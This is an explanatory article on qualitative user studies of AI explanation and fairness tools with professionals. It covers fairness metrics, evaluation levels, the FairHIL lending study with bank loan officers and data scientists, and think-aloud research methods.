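# Qualitative user studies of AI explanation and fairness tools with professionals

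## What these studies test, and on whom

Qualitative user studies of AI explanation and fairness tools are small studies in which researchers watch people, usually professionals, use software meant to make an AI model easier to understand or to check for unfair treatment. They belong to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and supply evidence for explainable AI (XAI), the branch of AI research that tries to make models' outputs understandable. Lending is a common setting. Banks use models to score loan applications, the law protects applicants against several kinds of discrimination, and applicants who are refused may want to know why.

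### Two kinds of tool

An explanation tool is software that shows why a model gave a particular output, for example by ranking the inputs that drove it. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, can produce such rankings for almost any model. Suppose a model trained on a bank's past loan decisions recommends refusing a new applicant. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model for similar applications. SHAP starts from the model's average output and divides the gap between that average and this applicant's score among the inputs. If the average score is 0.60 and this applicant's is 0.35, SHAP might attribute −0.20 to the loan amount, −0.12 to a short credit history and +0.07 to income, which add up to the gap of −0.25. A loan officer can see from this that the loan amount counted most,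 but not whether the bank should weigh it so heavily.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call this kind of account local because it gives the reasons for one specific decision. Their example is a rejected loan application. A global explanation describes general patterns in a model's decisions, and they expect it to be more useful to someone looking for bias.

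A fairness tool helps people check whether a model or a dataset treats groups or individuals unfairly. The simplest check compares acceptance rates. If the bank accepts 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 45 of 100 in another, the statistical parity difference is the gap between the two rates, 15 percentage points. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the disparate impact ratio, 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The name comes from US law, where disparate impact means that a process affects groups unequally, whether or not anybody intended it.

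Neither number is enough to determine whether the bank has done something wrong, so practitioners set thresholds. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ones: a ratio of at least 0.8, which follows legal standards, and a difference of at most 10 percentage points. The bank fails both. But a bank can meet one threshold and fail the other, because the same difference in percentage points produces a much lower ratio when few people get loans.

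| Accepted per 100, first group | Accepted per 100, second group | Difference (points) | Ratio | At most 10 points? | Ratio at least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 15 | 0.75 | no | no |
| 90 | 75 | 15 | 0.83 | no | yes |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | yes | no |

Both numbers measure group fairness, which compares outcomes between groups, typically ones the law protects, such as women or older people. Neither depends on whether the applicants could repay. Some other group measures do. Equal opportunity, for example, compares acceptance rates only among applicants who truly qualify. Luo and colleagues report 109 fairness measures in the literature, with more than 20 in wide use, and improving a model on one can worsen it on another.

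Individual fairness means that similar people receive similar outcomes. For example, two loan applicants with the same income, debts and loan amount should get the same answer. A bank that drew lots and accepted half of each group would have a statistical parity difference of about zero but would still violate individual fairness badly. AI experts mostly check group fairness because there is no generally accepted way to measure how similar two applicants are.

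### The people in the studies

Researchers recruit participants from four groups. Model builders, such as data scientists, train the model and want to find its faults before release. Domain practitioners, such as loan officers or fraud analysts, are professionals in the field where the model is used. They know the cases well but often have little formal knowledge of AI. Decision subjects, such as loan applicants, are the people affected by the model's output. Online stand-ins are paid workers from platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk who play the part of users, because real users are expensive and hard to recruit. Students often fill the same role.

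A result for one group of professionals may not hold for another, because the groups have different knowledge and want different things from a tool. When Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, developed FairHIL, a fairness tool for lending, the loan officers they consulted cared mainly about individual applicants and what each could afford, while the data scientists wanted group measures. A tool that showed only group statistics could therefore suit the data scientists but not the loan officers.

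Decision subjects also differ from AI experts in which features they consider important for fairness. Luo and colleagues asked 30 people without AI expertise to decide which of 20 features in a credit dataset mattered for fairness. AI experts working with this dataset often select three: age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The 26 participants whose choices the researchers analysed in full picked about six on average, and 19 of the 20 features got at least one vote. Fifteen people picked the feature that records whether the applicant has a telephone.

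*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) found that AI training did not protect people from misreading explanations. Participants with and without an AI background watched three robots carry out the same sequence of actions, fetching supplies across a field of boulders and lava. Only the explanations differed: one robot gave reasons in plain language, one described its actions without reasons, and one displayed the numbers behind its choices. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, for different reasons, and the people with an AI background were more prone to it. The task was very different from bank work, so the experiment cannot predict how a particular loan officer and a particular data scientist will differ, but it does give reason to distrust a tool that only its builders have tried.

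Stand-ins are a further problem because they lack the intended users' expertise and stake in the outcome. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* cites a disability researcher's example that developers often test tools for blind people on sighted people in blindfolds. A blindfolded tester can report that a button is hard to find but lacks the habits a blind user has built up over years. A loan officer's sense of which applications look odd is a similar habit, which an online worker seeing a loan application for the first time does not have.

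### Improving a design and judging it

Studies also differ in purpose. In a formative study, researchers look for where people get stuck and what they misread or miss, then produce a list of changes to improve the design. A summative study tests whether the tool helps and by how much, which requires a measure of success fixed in advance, something to compare the tool with, and enough observations to separate an effect from chance.

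A formative study can take place before or after a prototype is built. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, uses "formative" for work that identifies users' needs before anyone builds an interface, and reports that projects starting from such needs are rare. Nakao and colleagues tested a working prototype, FairHIL, and called their sessions an evaluation, but they chose not to measure task success, meaning whether participants reached a correct or demonstrably better result, because they considered fairness too subjective. Instead, they sought feedback that would suggest improvements. Such sessions can show that loan officers misunderstand a label, but not that the tool makes their decisions fairer.

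A typical session lasts about an hour and involves one participant and one researcher, in person or over a video call. It begins with a consent form and some questions about the participant's job and experience. The researcher then introduces the scenario and the tool, sometimes with a short video. In the main part, the participant sets up the tool, explores the data and then explores the model, thinking aloud throughout. The researcher may ask follow-up questions but should not steer the participant. At the end, the participant fills in one or two short questionnaires, commonly on how useful the tool seemed and how much effort it took. The researchers later transcribe the recording and sort passages from the transcript into themes.

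The FairHIL sessions had an hour to cover seven components and the questionnaires. Each component got well under ten minutes, so participants' comments on any one of them were close to first impressions. Luo and colleagues gave their participants nearly two hours: 15 minutes of preparation, about 85 minutes on three tasks, and a closing questionnaire.

### Three levels of evaluation

Most discussions of evidence in this field still start from Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification, which sorts evaluations by how close they come to the real use of an explanation.

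Application-grounded evaluation is at the top, with real users doing real tasks. At the bank, loan officers would decide actual applications while researchers checked whether the explanations led to better decisions or helped the officers catch more of the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shortened or partial version of the task, as long as domain experts do it. They also recommend a demanding baseline, which is how well people do with explanations written by other people.

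Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplified tasks, so researchers can recruit many lay participants cheaply. In forward simulation, a common exercise, participants see a loan application and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what would need to change for a refused applicant to get the loan. In another exercise, participants see two explanations and pick the better one.

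Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a property of the explanation as a proxy for its quality, such as how few inputs it lists or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, and possibly when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

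Simpler evaluations are useful only if their results predict whether explanations help people make real decisions, and that link is weak where researchers have examined it. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, cite an experiment in which people's success at forward simulation (predicting the model's output) did not predict whether the same explanations helped them with a real decision. On computed scores, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that researchers had long assumed that more correct explanations produce better understanding, without an experiment that varied correctness at controlled levels. They ran one with 200 participants. People's own opinions can also mislead. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?*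 (2023) describes a test of explanations for matching conference papers to reviewers. Most of the stand-in users who saw highlighted text believed that it helped them, but those who saw it made statistically worse decisions.

A study with real professionals can still mislead if its task is unrealistic. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated an experiment in which explanations had appeared to make fraud analysts at an online retailer more accurate at reviewing suspicious transactions. In the earlier experiment, half the transactions were fraudulent, every error counted equally, and analysts could only accept or reject. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the true fraud rate of 15%, weighted errors by the money they cost the merchant, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also used more transactions. They found no evidence that any of three popular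 explanation methods improved the analysts' performance. They had recruited the same analysts as before, so a change of participants cannot explain the different result.

Sessions like those with FairHIL don't fit neatly into this scheme. They are near the top level because they involve the right people and a fairly realistic task, but they lack the measured outcome that makes studies at that level authoritative.

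### How few papers test on people

Most explainable-AI papers do not test anything on people. The largest recent count is in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a database of scientific literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested testing on people. The team read those papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had run some kind of human evaluation.

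That figure is probably too low. To pass the filter, a title or abstract needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "User study" was not among the accepted phrases, so the filter would have excluded a paper that mentioned only a "think-aloud user study", as the FairHIL abstract does. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) identified 97 papers with human assessments in just nine conference series over five years, and Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies. Those 607 papers would be 3.3% of Suh's total, but the comparison is rough because the two teams searched differently. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five included an evaluation with users. The share depends heavily on which papers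 are included in the total, but it is a minority on any of these counts.

Papers that include people do not always choose suitable participants. Of the 128 that Suh identified, 13 did not report how many participants they had, many relied on college students, and some had only two or three domain experts. Some asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable. Pičulin and colleagues judged most of the user studies in their much larger collection to be far removed from real users and settings. Most also had no baseline or placebo explanation for comparison.

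## The FairHIL study with loan officers and data scientists

The researchers who built FairHIL tested it with its intended users, loan officers and data scientists at Intesa Sanpaolo, one of Italy's largest banks. HIL stands for "human in the loop", meaning that a person can inspect and question what a model does. The team came from the technology company Fujitsu, City, University of London, and the bank. Nakao and colleagues report in their published article that Fujitsu paid for the university's work under a research contract, and that two of them worked at the bank, one as a senior data scientist and the other as an AI ethicist and legal advisor. They reported no conflict of interest.

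Most fairness tools of the time were for people who build models. The What-If Tool lets a data scientist change an applicant's details and see how the model's output changes, and FairVis compares a model's performance across subgroups. The makers of another tool, Silva, however, claimed that novices could use it. Nakao and colleagues wanted FairHIL to suit loan officers as well as data scientists, and they adopted Silva's idea of drawing a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects.

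*Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency* (Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's method. Researchers first hold workshops with three to six people from each group of users and design a tool from what they learn. They then test it on more people, because a design that suits six people may not suit others. The team first used this method with members of the public, holding workshops with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan and finishing with an online study of 388. They then repeated the process with the bank's staff, which led to FairHIL.

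### The workshops

Six loan officers and six data scientists took part in separate groups, without pay. The whole study took place online because of Covid-19 restrictions. Five of the loan officers had granted loans in branches across Italy, and one of them had managed a branch. Four of the data scientists already spent much of their time on AI fairness, so they probably knew more about it than most data scientists.

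Each group met twice, for two hours at a time. In September 2020, participants discussed for half an hour what makes a loan decision fair, then spent an hour examining 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications from the bank and the decisions on them. Each application had 26 features, such as the applicant's age, gender, nationality and household income, the amount and purpose of the loan, and the bank's own credit score. Participants had received the data beforehand and investigated it however they liked. The researchers could draw charts on request during the call, such as acceptance rates by age. In the last half hour, participants reacted to a simple causal graph that an algorithm had derived from the bank's data.

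A researcher then analysed the recordings and built a clickable mock-up. The same groups met again in November and watched over a shared screen as the researcher clicked through it. Only part of the mock-up worked, but that was enough to explore how citizenship, gender, credit risk, loan amount and number of instalments were related. Participants' comments on a demonstration can show that a chart is confusing, but not where people get stuck when they work alone.

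Loan officers saw the model as an aid to human judgement. One, who had spent two years in a small-town branch, said that staff there had "soft information" about customers that could help the system reach the right decision. Data scientists instead leaned towards having people check the model before the bank adopted it. Loan officers would therefore need a fairness tool while deciding a single application, and data scientists while judging a whole model.

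Their criteria differed in the same way. Loan officers agreed that banks could disadvantage whole groups, such as young people and foreigners, but they talked mostly about individuals. One asked why a person who could afford a loan should get a different answer for a car than for healthcare. They returned most often to affordability, which they judged by comparing an applicant's income and outgoings. Data scientists expected the tool to offer many group measures. They seemed to avoid individual fairness, and one asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?"

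Loan officers and data scientists both wanted to see acceptance rates for the features they considered sensitive, and both thought it unfair for a model to use gender or citizenship. They disagreed more about age. Young applicants often have no credit history, and a bank may see an older applicant with a long repayment period as a risk.

One loan officer noticed that the bank rejected foreign applicants about 10 percentage points more often than Italians. Another saw a similar difference and found "nothing unusual" in it, because citizens usually earn more than people from abroad. Neither disputed the figures, but they disagreed about whether lower income justifies the gap, which the statistical parity difference cannot settle.

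### From requests to requirements

Nakao and colleagues drew 37 requirements from the discussions. Both groups asked for 25 of them, data scientists alone for ten, and loan officers alone for two. The researchers were surprised by how much the groups had in common. Some of the overlap may come from the method, since both groups examined the same data and reacted to the same graph and mock-up.

| What came up in the workshops | Who raised it | What the team built |
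|---|---|---|
| Judging applicants by what they can afford | Mainly loan officers | A builder for custom metrics |
| A choice of group fairness measures | Mainly data scientists | Five measures for data scientists, one for loan officers |
| How features affect each other and the decision | Both | A causal graph |
| Acceptance rates for combinations such as young foreign women | Both | Cards showing the rate for each subgroup |
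| Similar applications with different outcomes | Both | A chart for comparing applications |
| Unfamiliar terms such as "target" and "precision" | Loan officers | Written explanations throughout the tool |

Two requests came only from loan officers. One was for a way to change an applicant's details and see whether the decision would change, which none of FairHIL's components offered. The other was for a way to tell data scientists which features the model should not use. FairHIL partly met this request by letting users mark a feature as unfair for later discussion. The team left out anything that would change the model itself, such as deleting a feature or reducing its weight, because the project was about finding unfairness, not correcting it.

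### The interface

Users began by loading a dataset, naming the target and marking the sensitive features. The target is the outcome the model predicts, here whether the bank accepts or rejects the application. Sensitive features are those that could lead to discrimination, such as gender. Data scientists also chose a prediction model and one or more fairness measures, while loan officers skipped these choices to keep the setup simple.

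The main screen had one tab for the bank's past decisions and another for the model's predictions, so that users could check whether an unfair pattern was already in the data or only appeared in the model. FairHIL had seven components:

- **Metrics choice**, where users picked fairness measures or built their own.
- **System overview**, which gave the number of applications and the overall acceptance rate.
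- **Causal graph**, which showed how features affected each other and the decision.
- **Features and relationships**, a panel with details of whatever the user clicked in the graph.
- **Feature combinations**, which showed acceptance rates for subgroups defined by up to three features.
- **Dataset**, a table of all the applications that users could sort and filter.
- **Compare applications**, which set one application against the others.

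In the custom metric builder, data scientists could choose among the statistical parity difference, disparate impact, the equal opportunity difference and two less familiar measures, the average odds difference and the Theil index. The average odds difference averages two gaps between groups, one in how often the model accepts qualified applicants and one in how often it accepts unqualified ones. The Theil index comes from economics, where it measures income inequality. Loan officers got only the statistical parity difference, which the team considered relatively simple.

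Since none of these captures affordability, both groups could also write their own formula. They named it, picked features from a list and joined them with basic mathematical operators. A loan officer might define affordability as monthly income minus outgoings, divided by the monthly instalment. An applicant with an income of €2,000, outgoings of €1,200 and an instalment of €400 would score 2. With outgoings of €1,700, the score would be 0.75, so the applicant could not cover the instalment. Nakao and colleagues called such a formula an informal metric because it produces a new feature for each applicant rather than measuring how the bank treats groups.

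The causal graph showed each feature as a box in a ring, with arrows between the boxes and a circle for the target. Thicker arrows meant stronger relationships, and larger boxes meant features that affected more of the others. Sensitive features were gold. Inside each box, small bars showed the acceptance rate for each value of the feature, and another bar showed the feature's statistical parity difference. The model tab also used stronger colours for features with more weight in the model. Because a graph of all the features was crowded, users could hide those that did not interest them.

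The graph was meant to reveal indirect effects. A table of acceptance rates by gender would show a gap but not the path that produced it. In the first workshop, a data scientist pointed out that gender affected the decision through the credit risk level, and that the bank would have to ask whether it accepted this. If the bank removed gender from the model, the risk level would still carry some of gender's influence.

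An algorithm infers the arrows in the graph, so they can be wrong. Two features can be related because the first affects the second, because the second affects the first, or because something else affects both, and past loan data is often not enough to tell which. Nakao and colleagues describe a process in which domain experts check the results after automatic discovery. Loan officers could do some of this checking, but only if they treated the graph as a set of guesses.

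When a user selected an application, FairHIL drew every other application as a dot, blue for those the bank had accepted and red for those it had rejected. The higher the dot, the more similar that application was to the selected one. If the bank had accepted the selected application, a red dot near the top might be a case of individual unfairness. The user could click on it to see the two applications side by side, with the features that differed most at the top. In the model tab, each dot's horizontal position showed the model's confidence in its prediction.

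The team measured similarity with the Pearson correlation coefficient. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the values of feature *i* in two applications, and *ā* and *b̄* are the averages of each application's values, the coefficient is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

The correlation between two applicants reaches its maximum of 1 when their lists of values rise and fall together in exact proportion. This makes it an odd way to compare borrowers. If the only features are income, loan amount and existing debt, an applicant with €30,000, €10,000 and €2,000 and another with €60,000, €20,000 and €4,000 have a correlation of exactly 1, although the second earns twice as much and wants to borrow twice as much. The team noted that other measures of similarity would also work in the chart. The choice of measure determines which pairs of applicants the user sees as similar enough to deserve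 the same answer.

### The evaluation sessions

Seventeen of the bank's staff tried FairHIL, each in a one-hour online session with a researcher. The eight loan officers were 38 years old on average, and six knew nothing about AI fairness. The nine data scientists were about six years younger on average, and seven had at least heard of fair machine learning.

Stumpf and colleagues report that participants worked through ten tasks, from setting up the dataset to exploring it with the different components. The sessions concentrated on the dataset tab because the model tab was very similar. The researchers encouraged participants to think aloud and to say whether and how they would use each component.

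Two questionnaires followed. On the first, participants rated their agreement with five statements on a seven-point scale:

- The prototype helped them assess fairness effectively.
- It gave them the information they needed.
- It gave enough detail.
- It had the functions they needed.
- It supported the way they reason when making a decision.

They could also add comments. The second was a simplified version of the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that measures workload on six scales: mental, physical and temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration.

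The researchers used thematic analysis, sorting passages from the recordings and written comments into themes. For each component, they looked at whether people understood it, how they used it and whether they found it useful. They did not measure task success, and a later section discusses whether they could have.

### What participants understood

Nakao and colleagues judged the explanations of AI and fairness concepts "mainly successful", but loan officers had trouble with two concepts that the whole tool depended on. Five of the eight misunderstood "target" and four misunderstood "sensitive feature", often taking both terms to mean any feature that mattered to the decision. A loan officer who makes this mistake during setup could mark income as sensitive because it strongly affects whether people get loans. The graph would then draw attention to income, and the user might overlook gender.

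All 17 participants considered the causal graph very intuitive, but at least five of them had misunderstood the target at some point in the session. The target is one of the graph's main parts, since the arrows lead to it. These participants may have worked out what it meant by the time they reached the graph, but there is no way to tell without questions that tested whether they could read the graph correctly.

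Data scientists struggled mostly with the fairness measures. Both groups, but data scientists in particular, asked how the measures were calculated, which ones to choose and how to apply them. One data scientist said that the five descriptions would not help them judge "if I am being discriminatory". Participants looked at the scores but were much more interested in the relationships between features. The team concluded that a tool should show users what range of scores to expect and when a score indicates discrimination. Thresholds like the 0.8 ratio would be one way to do this.

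### What participants said they would use

Most of the other findings are counts of people who praised a component or said they would use it. The draft that Nakao and colleagues released before peer review gives these numbers:

| Component or feature | Response | Loan officers (of 8) | Data scientists (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom metric builder | Would use it | 4 | 7 |
| Feature combinations | Would use it | 7 | 9 |
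| Compare applications | Would use it | 6 | 9 |
| Highlighted sensitive features | Mentioned positively | 6 | 9 |
| Highlighted strong relationships | Mentioned positively | 7 | 8 |
| Importance of features in the model | Found it useful | 6 | 9 |
| Feature weights for one application | Found it useful | 5 | 7 |
| Model's confidence in its prediction | Found it useful | 3 | 4 |

A low count may mean only that some participants didn't mention a feature, not that they disliked it. Still, it is striking that only half the loan officers said they would use the metric builder, since it came largely from their colleagues' concern with affordability. Those who wanted it planned to calculate whether each applicant could afford the loan and accept those who could, regardless of gender or nationality. The data scientists wanted to add fairness measures that FairHIL lacked. The researchers pointed out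 that affordability is itself hard to define fairly. If foreigners earn less on average, a rule based on affordability will tend to accept fewer of them, even if the bank applies it equally to everyone.

The data scientists had shown little interest in individual fairness in the workshops, so the reactions to individual applications were less expected. In the evaluation, all nine said they would use the component for comparing applications, and everyone valued access to the raw data. Perhaps the data scientists were happy to look at individual fairness once a tool had calculated similarity for them.

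One loan officer, who had long believed that age mattered more than gender or citizenship, described the causal graph as "like a confirmation". Nakao and colleagues present this as a strength, since loan officers could use the graph to confirm or reject their hypotheses. However, the graph could also make people more certain of a mistaken belief if it contained the same mistake. Another loan officer compared a rejected application with an accepted one, saw that the rejected applicant had asked for much more money, and concluded that the amount was probably one of the main reasons. That is a sensible first guess, but two applications usually differ in several ways, and one pair cannot show which difference mattered.

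A third loan officer combined age, citizenship and income and found an acceptance rate of 54.2%, lower than expected. This participant called the tool "fantastic" because it showed where to concentrate "in order to avoid a lot of rejected". The researchers quote the remark as an example of using combinations to investigate bias, but the participant could equally have wanted to approve more loans for reasons that have little to do with fairness.

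Loan officers and data scientists gave similar ratings on the usefulness questionnaire, with loan officers slightly more positive. In the table of counts, however, a larger share of data scientists than of loan officers responded favourably in every row. The questionnaire differences were not statistically significant, but with groups of eight and nine, this is weak evidence that the two groups held the same views.

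The researchers judged the workload "acceptable", though that judgment needs a standard of comparison. Participants rated mental demand and effort relatively high, probably because the interface was complex and contained a lot of information. The researchers thought participants' good ratings of their own performance balanced this by indicating that the effort had been worthwhile, but those ratings measure only how successful participants felt.

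### The limitations the researchers stated

Nakao and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were too small for quantitative findings, but argued that the work was valuable for its detailed insight into what users need. They had not built a fully working system that loan officers and data scientists could try in their daily work. All the participants came from one bank and one kind of lending. The researchers did not expect other banks to handle loan applications very differently, but thought that professionals in other fields might judge fairness by other criteria.

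Because of the pandemic, Stumpf and colleagues designed the screens themselves and asked participants for comments. They would have preferred three longer, in-person workshops in which participants sketched designs or worked with paper prototypes. They also acknowledged that, in any setting, their method can build users' own biases into the tool, because it starts from how users already think rather than how they ought to. At a bank where staff regard a gap between citizens and foreigners as normal, a tool modelled closely on their reasoning may make the gap easier to explain away.

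The study with the bank also did not include loan applicants or regulators. The team's earlier workshops had involved members of the public, and later researchers have given the public a larger role. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes recent studies that let people express their own notions of fairness in their own language, whereas earlier studies mostly asked them to choose among the measures that AI experts use.

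## Think-aloud sessions

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they use a tool and a researcher observes. If a recording shows a loan officer repeatedly switching between two screens, the officer's remarks may reveal what they were looking for. Psychologists used the method long before usability testers adopted it in the early 1980s. It is now routine, and Alhadreti and Mayhew's *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* cites an international survey in which 98% of respondents had used it.

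The theory behind the method comes from the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) argued, when many of their colleagues distrusted anything people said about their own minds, that how much trust a report deserves depends on what people have to do mentally to produce it.

### Which thoughts people can report

Ericsson and Simon distinguished short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to (perhaps four at a time), from long-term memory, which holds far more but takes longer to retrieve from. People who think aloud put part of their short-term memory into words, so the recording cannot include a mental step that never passes through short-term memory.

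For example, a person multiplying 17 by 45 in their head holds the carried 3 in mind, and later the intermediate result of 315, and can report both. When they add 3 and 4, the answer comes straight from long-term memory, so they have no steps to report.

Ericsson and Simon sorted remarks into three levels. At Level 1, people speak words that are already in their minds, such as "carry the 3". At Level 2, they put into words a thought they have in another form, such as an image. For example, a loan officer might notice a thick arrow in FairHIL's causal graph and say "age is a big one". At Level 3, people have to think further before they can speak, for example to work out why they clicked on the arrow or to pick out the kind of thoughts the researcher wants to hear about.

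Only the first two levels should leave a person's thinking unchanged. Speaking at Level 1 adds nothing to short-term memory. Translating thoughts into words at Level 2 may slow people down, but they attend to the same things in the same order. Giving a reason brings new information into short-term memory, which has little room, and this can redirect a person's thoughts. Any resulting change in behaviour or performance is called reactivity.

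Two early experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed fit this account. In 1973, Karpf had 40 people think aloud and 20 work as usual while they learned which feature, such as size or colour, identified the correct letter in each pair. The groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people thinking aloud took about 50% longer. In 1962, Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for every move found shorter solutions and later did much better on a harder version.

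Such an improvement is a problem when testing a tool. Alhadreti and Mayhew point out that researchers may miss faults that would trouble people at work if talking helps participants, and may fix faults that don't exist outside the test if talking hinders them.

### The classic procedure and the relaxed one

Researchers who follow the classic procedure try to keep participants to Levels 1 and 2. They tell participants to concentrate on the task and speak their thoughts without explaining them to anyone. A practice task comes first, because most people are used to making themselves clear to a listener. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) suggest multiplying 24 by 36, which ideally produces a string of fragments such as "carry the 2" and "one forty four". In *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013)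 also had participants count the windows in a friend's home, to practice putting a mental picture into words. During the real task, the researcher asks no questions and speaks only to say "please keep talking" when the participant falls silent.

Most usability testers are less strict. They ask participants why they pressed a key, whether they noticed a column, or whether something was easy to find. In 2000, Ted Boren and Judith Ramey reported that testers were citing Ericsson and Simon's theory in support of sessions that broke its rules. They had observed testers in the field and read testers' guidebooks. According to *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, they were probably the first to point out this gap between theory and practice.

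Boren and Ramey proposed a compromise rather than a simple return to the classic procedure. The tester says "mm hmm" from time to time but asks for no explanations. A silent listener is unnatural too, since people in conversation expect some sign that the other person has heard them.

Testers relax the rules partly because they want to know why people get stuck, and classic sessions are not meant to collect reasons. Ericsson and Simon also excluded feelings, but in a fairness study, unease about how the bank has treated someone may be the first sign of a problem. *Usability Testing*, an essay on the method's drawbacks, cites a study in which 38–44% of the remarks in relaxed sessions were of medium or high relevance to finding usability problems. It also cites studies in which classic thinking aloud added little to what testers could see by watching.

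The classic procedure is also hard to carry out. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, compared four studies that had tried to follow it. Explanations and descriptions of problems made up between 14% and 34% of what participants said during the tasks. People who know they are testing a product may offer opinions of it without being asked.

Nakao and colleagues used a relaxed think-aloud procedure in the FairHIL sessions, asking participants for their reactions to each component as they used it. They wanted suggestions for improving the design, and the classic procedure would have produced few.

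### Talking during the task or afterwards

Researchers can also have people work in silence and talk afterwards, usually while watching a recording of their own screen. This is called retrospective think-aloud, and talking during the task is called concurrent think-aloud. Talking afterwards cannot affect how people did the task, but they may forget what they were thinking or fill the gaps with guesses.

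Forgetting seems to be a smaller problem than one might expect. In one experiment Hertzum describes, researchers tracked participants' eyes during the task and compared the record with what the participants said later. The two matched for 88% of the screen elements participants mentioned, and only 3% of the mentioned elements were ones they had not looked at. But eye tracking can confirm only that someone looked at a loan amount, not what they thought about it.

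Hertzum combined 29 studies containing 42 comparisons between thinking aloud during a task and doing so afterwards. Because the retrospective groups worked in silence, the comparisons also test whether talking affects performance. The two groups completed similar shares of their tasks across 16 comparisons with 520 people. Across nine comparisons with 270 people, those who talked while working took moderately longer, by 0.43 standard deviations. The number of usability problems that testers found per session did not differ significantly, but individual studies found differences in both directions, and the average is compatible with a moderate difference either way.

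The main drawback of the retrospective method is the time it takes. In one of the studies, participants needed 50 minutes to do the tasks while talking, and 87 minutes to do them in silence and then comment on the recording. The hour-long FairHIL sessions were already full, so having participants watch a recording would have meant leaving out much of the tool. Watching a recording can also be unpleasant. In a study with frail older people, the researchers stopped three of the five retrospective sessions because participants found it stressful to see their own mistakes.

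### How much talking changes behaviour

The largest body of evidence on reactivity is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011). Hertzum and Holmegaard summarise its results. In 47 studies with 1,995 participants, thinking aloud at Levels 1 and 2 slowed people down but did not otherwise affect their performance. In 27 studies with 875 participants, people also had to give explanations, and whether they did so accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance. These results strongly support the theory, although Ericsson himself was one of the three researchers.

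Later researchers have reported exceptions that an average over many tasks can hide. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) found that people who thought aloud solved fewer spatial problems than people who didn't, but about as many verbal ones. Describing a picture in words may interfere with visual thinking. This matters when studying tools that rely on charts, such as FairHIL, which has a causal graph and a plot of similar applications.

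Interruptions are another exception. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes, half of them thinking aloud in the classic way. In most rounds, a small matching task interrupted participants every 15 to 25 seconds, announced by a sound, a flash on the screen or both. Thinking aloud made participants slower to respond to the interruptions. It also changed how often they broke the code and how long they took, and these effects varied with the kind of interruption. Time pressure did not change the effects of thinking aloud. Bank branches are full of interruptions, so classic thinking aloud may affect participants' behaviour least on a quiet video call.

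The results for relaxed sessions are less consistent. *Scrutinising usability evaluation* (Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, 2009) compared classic thinking aloud, relaxed thinking aloud and silence on websites. Classic thinking aloud made tasks take longer but had little or no other effect. In relaxed sessions, people also took longer, looked around the screen more, navigated more within and between pages, and reported a higher mental workload. The experiment had only eight participants.

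Zhao, McDonald and Edwards (2012), in *The Impact of two different think-aloud instructions in a usability test*, varied only the instruction. Eight participants received the classic, neutral instruction, and another eight were asked to give explanations and comment on their experience as users. The two groups performed equally well, but the second group reported a higher workload and said they had concentrated on finding faults in the interface. They revealed more problems, but most of the problems that only they revealed were minor.

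Alhadreti and Mayhew ran a larger test in which 60 students each tried nine tasks on a university library website they had never used. Twenty followed the classic procedure, with a reminder to keep talking if they were silent for 15 seconds. Another twenty had a tester who made Boren and Ramey's "mm hmm" noises. The other twenty had a tester who asked for explanations, opinions, expectations and suggestions.

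| Average per participant | Classic | Tester acknowledges | Tester asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (of 9) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Minutes on the tasks | 25.2 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Mouse clicks | 105 | 109 | 125 |
| Pages viewed | 35 | 37 | 44 |
| Usability problems found | 11.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| How disturbing the tester was (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

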